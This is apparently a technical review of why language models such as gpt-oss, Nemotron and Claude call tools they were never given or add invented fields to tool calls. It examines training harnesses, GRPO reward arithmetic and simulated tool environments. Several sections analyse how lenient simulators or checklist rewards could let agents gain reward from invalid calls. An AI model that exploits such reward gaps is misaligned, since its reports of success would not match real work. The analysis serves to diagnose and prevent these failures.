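Mavrin then looked for other tools that gpt-oss might have learned. He gave the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, 651 pieces of reasoning with no tool definitions and recorded which tools it tried to call. It called `container.exec` about 31 times (4.8%), `repo_browser.print_tree` about 22 times (3.4%) and `repo_browser.apply_patch` about 8 times (1.2%).

The model may have copied some of these calls from the reasoning, which apparently came from logs of earlier agent runs. Mavrin doesn't mention removing tool names from it. But he also used prompts written for particular kinds of task, and when the prompt asked the model to explore a repository, it called `print_tree` 29.4% of the time, still with no tools defined.

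To find the rest of the `repo_browser` group, Mavrin asked the model 160 times to list its tools. It named more than 170, most of them in fewer than 2% of the answers. He then compared these lists with the tools the model had actually called in 1,201 samples without tool definitions:

| `repo_browser` tool | Answers that named it | Calls | Mavrin's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| `print_tree` | 28.1% | 101 | Confirmed |
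| `search` | 34.4% | 11 | Confirmed |
| `open_file` | 44.4% | 3 | Confirmed |
| `apply_patch` | 2.5% | 8 | Confirmed |
| `list_files` | 10.6% | 2 | Likely alias |
| `read_file` | 25.0% | 1 | Likely alias |
| `delete_file` | 8.8% | 0 | Made up |
| `write_file` | 7.5% | 0 | Made up |

Mavrin uses "confirmed" to mean that the model both named and called the tool. OpenAI has not confirmed the list. The evidence is strong for `print_tree`, but `open_file` has only one more call than `list_files`, which Mavrin classifies as an alias for one of the main tools. The absence of calls to `delete_file` is also weak evidence, because the targeted prompts apparently covered only listing, searching, reading and patching. Still, `delete_file` would have been redundant if the model had `apply_patch`, which can also create and delete files.

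The tools the model listed were a poor predictor of the tools it called. It named `read_file` in a quarter of its answers but called it once, whereas it rarely named `apply_patch` but called it eight times. It also described plausible parameters, such as `encoding` and `case_sensitive`, that it never used in a call. This may be because training gave it practice in calling tools but not in describing them. A model asked which tools it learned in training is therefore likely to list many invented ones.

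The arguments in the calls are further evidence. When Mavrin asked the model to call `print_tree` by name, all 108 calls included `path` and 99% included `depth`. A model that was guessing might have varied more, for example by writing `max_depth`, although it could also have settled on one guess. The 32 calls to `open_file` were less consistent, with 72% including `path` and about a quarter using `file_path`. This is what one would expect if the model knew `print_tree` well and was partly guessing at `open_file`.

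### What happens when the tools are defined

Mavrin next put the definitions of the inferred tools in the prompt, and calls to the aliases disappeared. On suitable prompts, the model's use of `print_tree` rose from 29.4% to 98.6%, `search` from 3.8% to 58.8%, and `open_file` from 1.2% to 21.2%.

This is useful to anyone running gpt-oss, but it is weaker evidence about training than it may seem. Most models use a tool more often once it appears in their prompt, and a model that follows its tool list will drop other names. A better test would define `list_files` and leave out `print_tree`. If the model kept calling `print_tree`, training would be a more likely source of the name. Mavrin could also have defined a tool with a newly made-up name to measure how much defining any tool increases its use.

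OpenAI's guide to the gpt-oss message format puts a developer's own functions in the "developer" message, while the repository puts the built-in browser and Python tools in the "system" message. Mavrin found that gpt-oss called the `repo_browser` tools reliably when he defined them in the system message but not when he defined them in the developer message, though he gives no figures for the latter. This suggests that OpenAI had presented them as built-in tools during training.

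With these tools and a harness that used the model's own message format, gpt-oss-20b solved 60.4% of SWE-bench Verified at its highest reasoning setting, compared with the 60.7% that OpenAI published. The match suggests that the inferred tools were good enough for the model to work normally, but they may not be the original ones, since a capable model can learn a new tool from its definition. Mavrin also changed the message format, and the low leaderboard score came from the larger model, so we can't tell from this result how much the missing tools contributed to that score.

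### Where `repo_browser` came from

The case for `repo_browser` as a tracer depends on when the name became public, which nobody appears to have established. In the GitHub discussion *ollama and oss-gpt-20b can't call tools*, a user of the coding assistant Continue describes gpt-oss-20b trying to use `repo_browser.print_tree`, after which nothing happened. The user's post is about a released gpt-oss model, so it can't date from before August 2025. It also repeats a name that the model produced, so it isn't evidence that the name had an independent public source.

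An easy check would be to search code collected before June 2024, such as The Stack v2, for the tool's name. If the name appears there, the model could have learned it in pretraining. If it doesn't, the case for post-training is stronger but not certain, because OpenAI's pretraining data may include private material. Developers can also add transcripts of their own agents to pretraining data, in which case a private tool name wouldn't show which stage of training it came from.

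OpenAI has published little that would settle the question. Its model card lists browsing, Python and functions supplied by developers as the tools OpenAI taught the models to use, but not `repo_browser`. OpenAI does say that it tested the models on coding with a terminal tool similar to the one in Codex, such as an `exec` tool, which fits the calls to `container.exec`.

Another possible origin is a blend of familiar names, like the package `react-codeshift`. OpenAI writes in its repository that it trained gpt-oss on a tool called `browser`, with the methods `search`, `open` and `find`. The tools that Mavrin inferred include `repo_browser.search` and `repo_browser.open_file`, and `find` is among the aliases. A model trained to browse the web with these methods might extend the pattern to code repositories and invent tools for them. This could explain `open_file` well, but not why the model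 called `print_tree` far more than any other tool in the group, since `browser` has nothing like it.

If the blend explanation is right, the calls would still depend on post-training, which taught the model the original `browser` tool. But they would be ordinary inventions, and Mavrin would be wrong to describe them as calls to tools from the training distribution.

### The same failure in a Nemotron model

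*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) reported a similar failure in a model from another company. The researchers tested three sizes of NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 and one Mistral model in their own harness. In one version, the models had a shell and separate tools for reading, writing, editing and searching files. In the other, they had to do all of this through the shell. The table shows the share of tasks each model solved on SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks.

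| Model | SWE-bench: all tools | SWE-bench: shell only | Terminal-Bench: all tools | Terminal-Bench: shell only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 10.2% | 13.5% | 3.4% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 42.4% | 28.1% | 23.6% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 69.4% | 44.9% | 50.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6% | 45.4% | 37.1% | 43.8% |

The smallest Nemotron model kept calling tools it no longer had. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its shell-only runs ended after such calls, and the average run length fell from 71 turns to 15. The shell could have done the work, so the right response was to use it rather than abstain.

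Fan and colleagues attribute these calls to patterns that the model learned in training. This is plausible, but the main text doesn't name the tools, so readers can't trace a name that existed only in training. If the model called `read_file` or `edit_file`, it could have learned the names from public code for coding agents, or worked them out from the task. The prompt is a less likely source, because Fan and colleagues rewrote the shell-only instructions to remove references to the missing tools. Comparing the names in the logs with the tools in NVIDIA's training data would be a much better test.

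The larger Nemotron models lost little performance, or even improved, without the file tools. They presumably trained on similar tools, so learning a tool's name doesn't necessarily make a model call it when it's unavailable. A more capable model may be better at calling only the tools it's given. Fan and colleagues caution that the models may also differ in training and in their experience with tool interfaces, and they ran each task only once per setting.

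A drop in score is not enough to diagnose the problem, because missing file tools can make a task harder even for a model that never calls them. The Mistral model lost 23 points on SWE-bench when it had only the shell, and a third of its runs ended without an edit to any file, but Fan and colleagues don't attribute this to undefined tools.

The harness affects how much damage an undefined call does. Mavrin's harness treats an unknown tool as a recoverable error and lets the model try again, whereas undefined calls ended most of the small Nemotron model's runs on Terminal-Bench. A low score in a new harness may therefore reflect how the harness handles errors as well as how many the model makes.

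### Which part of post-training?

If gpt-oss did learn these names in post-training, reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate, though not the only possible one. OpenAI's model card says gpt-oss learned to use tools through reinforcement learning similar to that used for o3, an earlier reasoning model.

But supervised fine-tuning on agent runs that used `print_tree` could have taught the name more directly. *Introducing gpt-oss* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the training as a mix of reinforcement learning and techniques informed by OpenAI's internal models, including o3. If gpt-oss was trained to imitate another model's runs, it could have learned the name of a tool it never used itself.

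Mavrin's experiments can't distinguish these possibilities, because he tested only the released models. OpenAI has not released the base models or a checkpoint from between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. With such a checkpoint, researchers could repeat the tests without tool definitions and see whether the model already called `print_tree` before reinforcement learning.

The tracer also explains only which name the model chooses, not why it calls a tool when it has none. A reward for guessing could play a part in that. The model card reports that gpt-oss-20b answered 6.7% of the questions in SimpleQA, a factual test, correctly and 91.4% incorrectly, so it declined to answer only about 2%. A model that so rarely declines to answer may also rarely refrain from calling tools. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to work both with and without the tools listed in the card. But if the coding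 tasks always came with `repo_browser`, the model would have had no practice doing them without it.

### A remembered tool in the wrong harness

A call to `print_tree` fails in the user's harness whether the model remembers the tool or made it up. If Mavrin is right that the model is remembering real tools, a developer can supply the tool, or map its name to an equivalent one, and keep a skill the model already has. For a made-up tool, there may be nothing suitable to supply.

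The distinction is harder to draw from a single report. In the OpenAI forum thread *Receiving an unknown tool "browser"*, a developer using the Assistants API reports calls to a `browser` tool that the API's documentation didn't list. Another user suggested that the model had learned it from training on ChatGPT conversations. ChatGPT did once have a tool of that name, and the reply quotes a later ChatGPT prompt with an instruction to stop using it. But `browser` is also an easy name to guess, and the call could have come from OpenAI's service passing on a hidden tool. The developer couldn't distinguish these causes without repeated samples from the model and a record of its tool list.

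## Claude's edit calls: invented fields and a forgiving harness

gpt-oss called tools that were not on its tool list. In Pi, Claude called an edit tool that was on the list but added an invented field, `requireUnique`. Ronacher, one of Pi's maintainers, described the problem in July 2026. He suspects that Anthropic trained its newer Claude models in a harness that forgives such errors.

Pi is an open-source agent. Zechner (2025), in *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent*, explains that he wrote it to work with models from many providers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Its edit tool replaces exact pieces of text in a file and can make several replacements in one call. The model writes the arguments in JSON, a text format for structured data. A valid call looks like this:

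```json
{
  "path": "server/config.py",
  "edits": [
    {
      "oldText": "TIMEOUT = 30",
      "newText": "TIMEOUT = 60"
    }
  ]
}
```

Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes write this instead:

```json
{
  "path": "server/config.py",
  "edits": [
    {
      "oldText": "TIMEOUT = 30",
      "newText": "TIMEOUT = 60",
      "requireUnique": true
    }
  ]
}
```

The model usually retries after Pi rejects the second call. In the invalid calls Ronacher inspected, the old and new text were correct to the byte.

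He lists 16 invented field names. Four of them would make sense as options for a search-and-replace tool: `unique`, `requireUnique`, `matchCase` and `forceMatchCount`. Four others look like the start of a second replacement: `oldText2`, `newText2`, `oldText_2` and `newText_2`. Most of the others, such as `type`, `id`, `notes` and `cost`, could belong to almost any JSON object. The oddest is `event.0.additionalProperties`, which resembles a fragment of a schema or an error message.

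### When the errors appear

Ronacher couldn't reproduce the error with a fresh prompt that only asked for an edit. He needed sessions from another developer, Petr Baudis, in which the model had read files and diagnosed a problem before it wrote a multi-line edit. When Ronacher continued Baudis's session, Opus 4.8 failed around 20% of the time. Removing the earlier thinking blocks (the reasoning the model writes before it acts) halved the failure rate. Strict mode, Anthropic's version of constrained decoding, eliminated the errors in his runs.

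None of the older Claude models showed the problem. This is his most important finding for attribution, because if the prompt and schema stay the same and only the newer models fail, the difference must come from the models or from how Anthropic serves them. It is also the finding he documents least. He doesn't list the older models or say how many calls he made with each. A model that fails 20% of the time would complete ten calls without an error about 11% of the time, so ten clean calls would be weak evidence. He also doesn't say whether the older models continued the same sessions, which matters because Opus 4.8 would also have passed with fresh prompts.

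Ronacher also recalls that Opus 4.5 adapted very well to unfamiliar edit tools when it launched in November 2025. Pi's *Changelog* dates the current edit schema to 29 March 2026, so he is mainly recalling other schemas. The old schema accepted either a single edit or a list of edits, and according to Pi's release notes, this mixture caused repeated invalid calls and retries. It's unclear from the notes which models made those calls or whether the calls contained invented fields, but the notes show that changing the schema alone can affect how often calls fail.

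Ronacher tested all of OpenAI's available Codex models except GPT-5.6, and none showed the problem. He left out Anthropic's Fable because he wasn't sure Anthropic would always answer his requests with that model.

### What Claude Code accepts, and what that implies about training

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. Its source is closed, but Ronacher read the minified program that Anthropic ships, which is compressed and hard for people to follow. By his reading, its edit tool has a flat list of arguments: `file_path`, `old_string`, `new_string` and an optional `replace_all`. The program accepts `old_str` for `old_string` and `path` for `file_path`. It also converts some values of the wrong type, repairs broken Unicode escapes and silently drops fields it doesn't recognise. It doesn't use strict mode.

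If Ronacher has read the code correctly, a stray `requireUnique` would do no harm in Claude Code. Anyone can download the program and check this. His explanation also assumes three things he could not observe: that Anthropic trained the newer models in Claude Code or something similar, that this training harness repaired the same errors, and that the repairs did not affect the reward. He calls this his strongest hypothesis and says outsiders can't know what happens in Anthropic's training environments.

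Anthropic plausibly trained the models in something like Claude Code, since a company has good reason to train a model for its main coding product. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Willison (2026) asked both team members how closely they work with the people who train the models. Cat Wu said the teams work closely together and often discuss what the next models should be able to do, but she didn't describe the harness Anthropic uses in training.

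The assumption about repairs is weaker, because the causation could run the other way. Claude Code may repair errors because Claude was already making them. A company with paying users will want to repair any call it can, whatever caused the fault, and it could still switch the repairs off for training. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* warns developers that, without constrained decoding, Claude may omit required fields or violate a schema in other ways. Repairing calls in the client is a normal precaution against such errors.

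### How much a forgiving harness changes the reward

Suppose each attempt at a task contains one edit call, 20% of the calls carry an extra field, and attempts with a valid call succeed 70% of the time. A success scores 1 and a failure 0. Under GRPO, what matters is each attempt's score relative to the average, which depends on what the harness does with the extra field:

| Harness's response to an extra field | Success with a valid call | Success with an extra field | Average | Valid call, relative to average | Extra field, relative to average |
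|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops it and makes the edit | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Returns an error and allows a retry | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.696 | +0.004 | −0.016 |
| Ends the run | 0.70 | 0 | 0.56 | +0.14 | −0.56 |

When the harness drops the invented field, training on average neither encourages nor discourages adding it. When an invalid call ends the run, the penalty is large and the model should soon stop adding the field.

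The middle row is the most surprising, because it describes a harness that rejects every invalid call, as Pi does. If the model can nearly always recover, the penalty is 35 times smaller than when the run ends. It is also hard to detect among the ordinary successes and failures. The difference of 0.02 between the two success rates would reach twice its standard error only after about 13,500 attempts. A large training run could include that many edits, but other influences on the reward might easily obscure such a small difference. So the model may learn little more from a harness that returns errors than from one that repairs invalid calls, unless the reward also penalizes the failed call. Subtracting 0.05 for each rejected call, for example, would put the extra field 0.056 below the average instead of 0.016.

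The zeros in the first row are a problem for Ronacher's explanation. A forgiving harness removes the penalty for the extra field, which can explain why an existing error survives training. But it doesn't favour calls that include the field, so it can't explain why the model began to write it, or why the rate rose from roughly zero in older models to 20% in one session with Opus 4.8.

The rate could still rise in a forgiving harness if the extra field appeared more often in attempts that succeed for other reasons, though nobody has shown that this happened to Claude. Suppose the model tends to add `requireUnique` when it has checked the file carefully, and those attempts succeed 75% of the time instead of 70%. If a fifth of attempts include the field and each success earns a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.71. Attempts with the field average 0.04 above that, and attempts without it average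 0.01 below. GRPO would then make the field more common even though the field did nothing.

A forgiving harness can also spread the error through imitation. If a developer fine-tunes a new model on an older model's successful runs, and the harness silently dropped stray fields in those runs, the recorded calls may still contain the fields. The new model would learn to write them from these examples, and should do so about as often as they appear there. Imitation alone therefore doesn't explain a large rise either, unless the older model was already making the error in Anthropic's harness.

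### A habit from Claude Code's edit tool

In Claude Code, an edit consists of the old text, the new text and sometimes `replace_all`. Ronacher also guesses that Opus 4.8 has learned to add one optional field after the two texts. Pi's schema has no such field, so the model would generate a plausible name each time, which would explain why the names vary so much.

This explanation doesn't depend on a forgiving harness. `replace_all` is valid in Claude Code, so a model could learn the same habit even if it trained in a completely strict version. If this is what happened, making the training harness stricter would change little, and training on many different edit schemas would help more. Either the habit or the leniency could be a cause without the other, though Ronacher treats them as parts of one account.

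The invented names only partly support the habit explanation. The four that look like search options fit it well, but `children` and `cost` don't. Neither `replace_all` nor `old_string` is on his list, although a strong habit from Claude Code might be expected to produce both. In the invalid calls, Opus 4.8 used Pi's own names for the two texts, so it had taken in at least part of the schema. A simple test would be to give Pi's edit tool a declared optional field such as `replaceAll`. If the model used that field and stopped inventing others, habit would be a much more likely cause.

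Anthropic ties some tools to particular models. In *Text editor tool*, it tells developers to use the version of its edit tool that matches their model, because older versions may not work with newer models. A Pi extension, described in Ecosyste.ms' *pi-anthropic-text-editor*, adds this tool to Pi. If the invented fields disappeared when the extension was in use, that would suggest that Pi's schema was part of the problem. It still wouldn't identify the training harness, because Claude Code doesn't follow the documented format, as Ronacher points out. Willison also notes that Claude Code's editing differs slightly from the documentation.

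The Codex models are a partial counterexample. OpenAI trained models on its own editing tool, `apply_patch`, but Ronacher saw no invented fields from them in Pi, so training on one company's tool is not enough to cause the error. However, `apply_patch` takes a block of patch text, so a model trained on it may be less likely to add an extra JSON field. OpenAI's service may also constrain the JSON more tightly than Anthropic's does by default, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

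### One wrong comma

The error might also begin with a single character. Based on leaked markup, Ronacher believes that Claude writes simple arguments directly but has to write a list of edits as JSON inside one argument. The new text in each edit is a string that may run to several hundred tokens, with its quotation marks and line breaks escaped. After closing that string, the model must write either `}` to end the object or a comma to continue it. Ronacher suggests that the model is least certain at this point.

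A wrong comma there almost guarantees an invented field. JSON requires another name after a comma, and the model has already used both names that Pi allows, so it can only repeat one or make up a new one. This would explain why the text before the comma is correct and why irrelevant names like `cost` appear. The names needn't come from post-training, since public code is full of JSON objects with fields like `type` and `id`.

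The slip also wouldn't have to be frequent. If each call contained five replacements and the model wrote a wrong comma after 4.4% of them, 20% of the calls would fail. Ronacher doesn't report how many replacements the failed calls contained or how long the strings were. A failure rate that rose steeply with the length of the new text would support this explanation.

But the older models presumably had to write the same nested JSON, and they didn't make the error in his tests. So the format may explain where in the call the error occurs, but something else has to explain why the newer models make it. The newer models may write longer edits, Anthropic may have changed how it encodes their calls, or training may have made the comma more likely.

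### Long sessions and earlier reasoning

Fresh prompts didn't produce the error, so Claude may be losing track of the schema in long sessions. The schema appears near the start of the prompt, and by the time of the edit the model has read several files and written a lot of reasoning. Removing the old thinking blocks halved the error rate, which fits this explanation because it also shortened the prompt. But the result fits equally well if something in the reasoning makes the extra field more likely. Replacing the blocks with neutral text of the same length would distinguish between the two explanations.

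Yin and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B misused an irrelevant tool more often with its thinking mode on. This looks similar to Ronacher's result, but the team switched off the reasoning just before the call, while Ronacher removed reasoning from earlier in the session.

The session may also have contained earlier invalid edit calls. Language models tend to continue patterns in their prompts, so a few calls with stray fields could make more of them likely, even if each had produced an error. Ronacher doesn't say whether he removed such calls. The 20% rate in one developer's session is also a poor estimate of how often the error occurs elsewhere, since Ronacher could see it only with that developer's transcripts.

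Training could still be the origin. If Anthropic trained Claude on long coding sessions in its own harness, a habit from that training should appear more in long coding sessions than in one-line requests to edit a file, which are much less like the training.

### Why strict mode can't identify the cause

Strict mode acts where the model might write the comma. If the model gives the comma a probability of 20% and the closing brace 80%, constrained decoding changes these to 0% and 100%. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* says this guarantees arguments that match the schema. To block extra fields, the schema must also forbid them. Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* explains that setting `additionalProperties` to false does this.

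Strict mode forces the brace whether the comma came from lenient training, a habit from Claude Code, the nested JSON or a long session, so its success doesn't favour any of these explanations. It also leaves the model's weights unchanged, which means the same model can make the same error in a harness without strict mode.

In strict mode, Anthropic limits how complex tool definitions can be, and requests that exceed the limits fail. Ronacher presumes this is why Claude Code doesn't use strict mode. He had also been sceptical of constrained decoding because it can lower the quality of a model's output, but he says this bug has considerably shifted his view.

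Pi could instead drop unknown fields, as Claude Code does. It already accepts some other faulty calls. Since version 0.64.0, Pi has been able to adjust arguments before checking them, and its edit tool uses this to support sessions that began under the old single-edit schema. Morph's *pi-mono*, a copy of Pi's code repository, records a later fix for edit lists sent as a text string.

Dropping an unknown field is riskier than either of these repairs. In Ronacher's example, `oldText2` and `newText2` are empty, so nothing is lost. If they had contained a real second replacement, Pi would have skipped it without reporting an error. Returning an error requires a retry but lets the model make the missing edit.

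Constrained decoding has a less obvious drawback when it is used during reinforcement learning. No attempt can contain an extra field, so GRPO has no failed attempt to compare with a valid one. The model gets no more training against the error than it would in a harness that silently drops the field, and it may start adding fields again when it runs without the constraint.

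## Simulated and validating environments: what they teach about invalid calls

Ronacher's explanation for Claude's edit calls depends on a training harness that nobody outside Anthropic can inspect. Other researchers have published the environments in which they train tool-using agents, so outsiders can check how those environments handle an invalid call. Many of them simulate the tools, which means that a language model or a small program responds to the agent's call instead of a real service.

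The main reasons to simulate tools are cost and speed. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *GTM* that real services charge for calls, limit how many a customer can make per minute, and need engineers to keep the connections working. If one training step involves 512 attempts with three web searches each, the searches alone take about 15 minutes at 100 searches a minute, a limit the paper gives as an example. *GTM* instead uses a model with 1.5 billion parameters to imitate the tools. In one experiment, this cut the average training step from 661 seconds to 105.

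Simulation also makes training easier to repeat and prevents accidents. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) chose it in *PhGPO* to avoid network variability and unintended side effects, which are a risk when an untrained agent can send emails or delete files.

### One call through a simulator

*CM2* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator for more than 5,000 tools and includes its prompt, so we can trace what would happen to an invalid call. For example, a tool called `get_stock_price` might declare only one parameter, `symbol`. An agent might call it with `symbol` set to `AAPL` and an undeclared parameter, `currency`, set to `EUR`.

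CM2 first looks for a recorded call with the same name and arguments and, if it finds one, replays the recorded response. The recordings come from a dataset from which the researchers removed dialogues that broke a tool's schema, so a call with an invented parameter shouldn't match any of them.

The call therefore goes to a language model, along with the tool's schema and examples of other calls from the same dialogue. The model's instructions are to return a minimal error, without hints, if arguments are invalid or missing. It is also instructed to adapt earlier results when the arguments are similar and to generate new ones when they are very different.

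The model could follow these instructions by returning an error, giving the price in dollars as if `currency` weren't there, or giving the price in euros. The euro price is the worst outcome for training because the invented parameter has worked. When a harness merely drops stray fields, an agent has no reason to add them, as the calculation for Claude's edit calls showed. But if a simulator makes them work and the user wanted euros, the invalid call may earn more reward than a valid one that leaves the agent to convert the price with another tool. The paper doesn't report how often anything like this happened.

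Checking the call against the schema might not help, because a schema that doesn't explicitly forbid extra fields allows `currency`.

An undeclared tool raises another problem because the prompt has a place for the tool's schema, and an undeclared tool has no schema. The surrounding program may reject the call before it reaches the language model, but the paper does not cover this case.

### What other environments do

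Some environments rely less on a language model's judgement. Fang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling*, wrote their tools as Python code that reads and changes a database. They used the resulting agent runs to train the AgentScaler family of models. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gecko*, put a rule-based check in front of the simulator.

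| Environment | What produces the response | Undeclared parameter | Undeclared tool | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhGPO | A language model | No check described | No check described | Reinforcement learning |
| CM2 | A recording or a language model | Prompt asks for an error | Not covered | Reinforcement learning |
| GTM | A small model trained for the job | Trained to return an error | Not covered | Reinforcement learning |
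| AgentScaler | Python code and a database | Not covered | Not covered | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Gecko | A language model, after a rule-based check | Rejected | Rejected | Correcting calls before real use |

PhGPO looks like the most lenient of these. Its simulator receives the tool's name and description, the arguments, the user's request and the recent history, and returns output that resembles a real tool's. If its language model is unavailable, the simulator can draw a response from a prepared pool or use a default template, so the response may have little to do with the call. The reward adds 0.5 for a call that appears to run and subtracts 0.5 for one that produces an error. If agents could write any call, an invented one that received a plausible response would earn the bonus.

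But PhGPO's agents apparently can't invent calls during training. The agent picks each tool from a fixed set, and the program picks the arguments from a stored list of common patterns for that tool. In one of the three benchmarks, the list averages only two patterns per tool. The program learns from successful runs which patterns to favour, but this doesn't change the model's weights. As with constrained decoding during reinforcement learning, the model can't write an invented parameter, so it gets no practice in avoiding one.

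AgentScaler's tools probably reject more invalid calls. An ordinary Python function raises an error when a call includes an argument it doesn't accept, and a program can't run a function that doesn't exist. But Fang and colleagues don't describe either case, and a wrapper around the functions could repair a call before it reaches them.

Even if the environment is strict, its errors may not teach the model to avoid invalid calls. AgentScaler used supervised fine-tuning on recorded runs, without reinforcement learning. Fang and colleagues kept runs in which a tool returned an error, provided they passed the other filters, so that the model would learn to recover. A run that changes the database can pass by leaving it in the correct state. The model learns to imitate every tool call in a kept run, apparently including the failed ones. If a failed call contained an invented parameter, the training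 would make the model more likely to use that parameter.

A simple fix is to treat the failed calls like the tools' responses, which the training already excludes from what the model imitates but leaves visible as context. This would let the model learn the recovery without learning the mistake. The paper doesn't report how many of the kept runs contained errors or how many of those errors came from invented names.

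CM2's reward could have a similar weakness. GPT-5 writes a checklist for each turn of a dialogue, and the agent earns reward for each item it satisfies by the end of the turn. CM2 instructs GPT-5 to assume that tool calls contain no errors, to leave failed attempts out of the checklist, and not to limit the number of calls. So although the environment returns an error for an invalid call, an agent that reads the error and tries again can still get full marks, as long as it doesn't run out of turns or context.

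Gecko is the only one of the five whose description clearly covers both cases. Before Gecko simulates a response, ordinary code checks that the tool exists and that the call includes all required arguments and no unsupported ones. If a check fails, Gecko returns an error message to the agent.

Gecko's published experiments don't train the agent. The agent tries out a plan in simulation, corrects it using the feedback, and then does the task with real tools. Removing the argument checks lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on one set of tasks from 72.0% to 70.5%. This measures how much the error messages help a finished model, not what a model would learn from them. The *Gecko* paper also proposes using the system for reinforcement learning, where its checks would make it well suited to serve as a strict environment. It criticises StableToolBench, an older simulator, for answering every call, including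 invalid ones.

### How often a simulator misses a faulty call

A language model instructed to return errors may not do so. Ren and colleagues trained GTM on four kinds of faulty call: wrong types, missing parameters, unsuitable values, and parameters that don't exist. In a test, it then detected 95.3% of the faulty calls and gave a helpful error message for 87.5%. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model of the same size without this training, detected 82.1%, and the 14B version detected 85.2%. A larger model judged these results, so the figures also reflect its mistakes. The paper doesn't give separate figures for invented parameters.

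Detection rates can also be misleading if a simulator rejects valid calls. InternLM2.5-1.8B detected 91.0% of the faulty calls, but only 3.0% of its responses to ordinary single calls met all the criteria. A training environment based on it would look strict, but the agent could learn little from its error messages about which calls were valid.

Gecko's results suggest using rules to check a tool call's syntax and a language model to check its meaning. In a test on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, Gecko caught every syntactic error, as expected, since code can compare a parameter's name with a list. It caught only 63% to 71% of semantic errors, such as giving a company's name where the tool expects its stock symbol, depending on the language model behind the check. Most invented tool and parameter names are syntactic errors, so a few lines of code before the simulator would be enough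 to reject them.

Invented functions inside a program are harder to catch. Ren and colleagues also trained a version of GTM to imitate a tool that compiles and runs CUDA code for NVIDIA's graphics processors. Calling a nonexistent function normally stops such code from compiling. The simulator was 90.65% accurate at predicting whether code would compile. The paper's precision and recall figures imply that it approved about 6% or 13% of the code that did not compile, depending on which outcome counts as positive. An agent training on this simulator would sometimes be told that code compiled when a real compiler would reject it. Some of that code could contain invented functions, but the paper doesn't break down the errors.

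### ToolRLA and the case for strictness

ToolRLA, from March 2026, provides the best published evidence for a strict environment. When its agent called an unknown tool, the environment returned an error with a list of the valid names. Invented calls fell from about 8% to below 1% after GRPO. ReCall-7B's rate rose under the same algorithm, so the strict environment may explain ToolRLA's drop.

But ToolRLA's prompt also listed the valid tool names. A model can learn to use that list simply because calling suitable tools solves more tasks, even if the environment never returns an error for an unknown name. Invented calls could therefore have fallen in such an environment too, as long as they were less useful than real ones.

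The supervised fine-tuning before GRPO is another possible cause, because it included examples of recovering from errors. A model that has learned to consult the list after a mistake may need little further training to consult it beforehand. Recovery could also weaken the strict environment's effect, because an agent that always recovers loses little reward for an invented call.

ToolRLA's error message both rejects the call and supplies the correct names. CM2's prompt, by contrast, forbids any guidance on how to fix a call. An environment that returned only "unknown tool" would be just as strict as ToolRLA's, but its agent might learn more slowly. To measure the effect of strictness, researchers would need a second ToolRLA run with the same prompt, examples and reward, in which calls to unknown tools returned plausible results.

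### Missing tools, renamed tools and real services

Several of these papers test their agents on tools that differ from those in training. Such tests could show whether an agent reads the tool list or repeats memorised calls, but they generally measure task success instead of counting invalid calls.

CM2 includes one test that is relevant to missing tools. In some multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard, a function the agent needs is missing at first, and the agent has to notice. The table compares these tasks with ordinary ones. Both later training methods started from the same initial model and used the same dialogues.

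| Training of the 8B base model | Ordinary tasks solved | Tasks with a missing function solved |
|---|---|---|
| Initial supervised fine-tuning | 24.5% | 19.0% |
| Followed by more supervised fine-tuning | 30.0% | 27.5% |
| Followed by reinforcement learning | 44.5% | 32.0% |

Reinforcement learning gave the best result on both kinds of task, but it helped far more on the ordinary ones. The gap between the two scores was 2.5 points after the extra fine-tuning and 12.5 points after reinforcement learning. We would expect this if the agent learned tool use more quickly than it learned to notice a missing tool. It doesn't show that the agent invented more tools, because an agent can fail the missing-tool tasks without inventing one.

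AgentScaler's results suggest a similar trade-off. Its developers tested it on the ACEBench benchmark, whose "special" category contains requests with missing or faulty details and requests that the available tools can't fulfil. The table gives accuracy before and after training.

| Starting model | Normal, English | Special, English | Normal, Chinese | Special, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking-4B | 43.3 → 70.3 | 84.7 → 76.7 | 34.7 → 70.8 | 85.3 → 70.0 |
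| Qwen3-8B | 71.4 → 69.2 | 75.3 → 76.7 | 80.3 → 75.2 | 72.7 → 79.3 |
| Qwen3-Thinking-30B | 64.7 → 76.7 | 86.7 → 82.7 | 73.4 → 85.3 | 86.7 → 83.3 |

In both languages, the two models that improved on normal requests got worse on special ones, and the 8B model did the reverse. This may be because training changed how readily each model calls a tool. If so, running calls against real code did not prevent that shift. But these are only three models, some of the changes are small, and the special category mixes several kinds of problem.

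CM2's agent performed well when the tools had new names. On ToolSandbox, another benchmark, it scored 74.1 with scrambled tool names and 69.8 when it had only the necessary tools under their usual names. The same model with extra supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning scored 62.4 and 55.7 respectively. An agent that had only memorised tool names should have done badly with scrambled names, as the smallest Nemotron model did when it lost its file tools. CM2's large and varied set of tools may have helped, but the paper doesn't test this.

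In PhGPO, Li and colleagues made a more drastic change by merging several common sequences of tools into single new tools and removing the originals. By updating the stored lists and training further, they recovered about 87% of the earlier performance with about 16% of the original reinforcement learning steps. Because the program can immediately remove a withdrawn tool from the agent's options, the experiment can't show whether the model would have kept calling the old tools.

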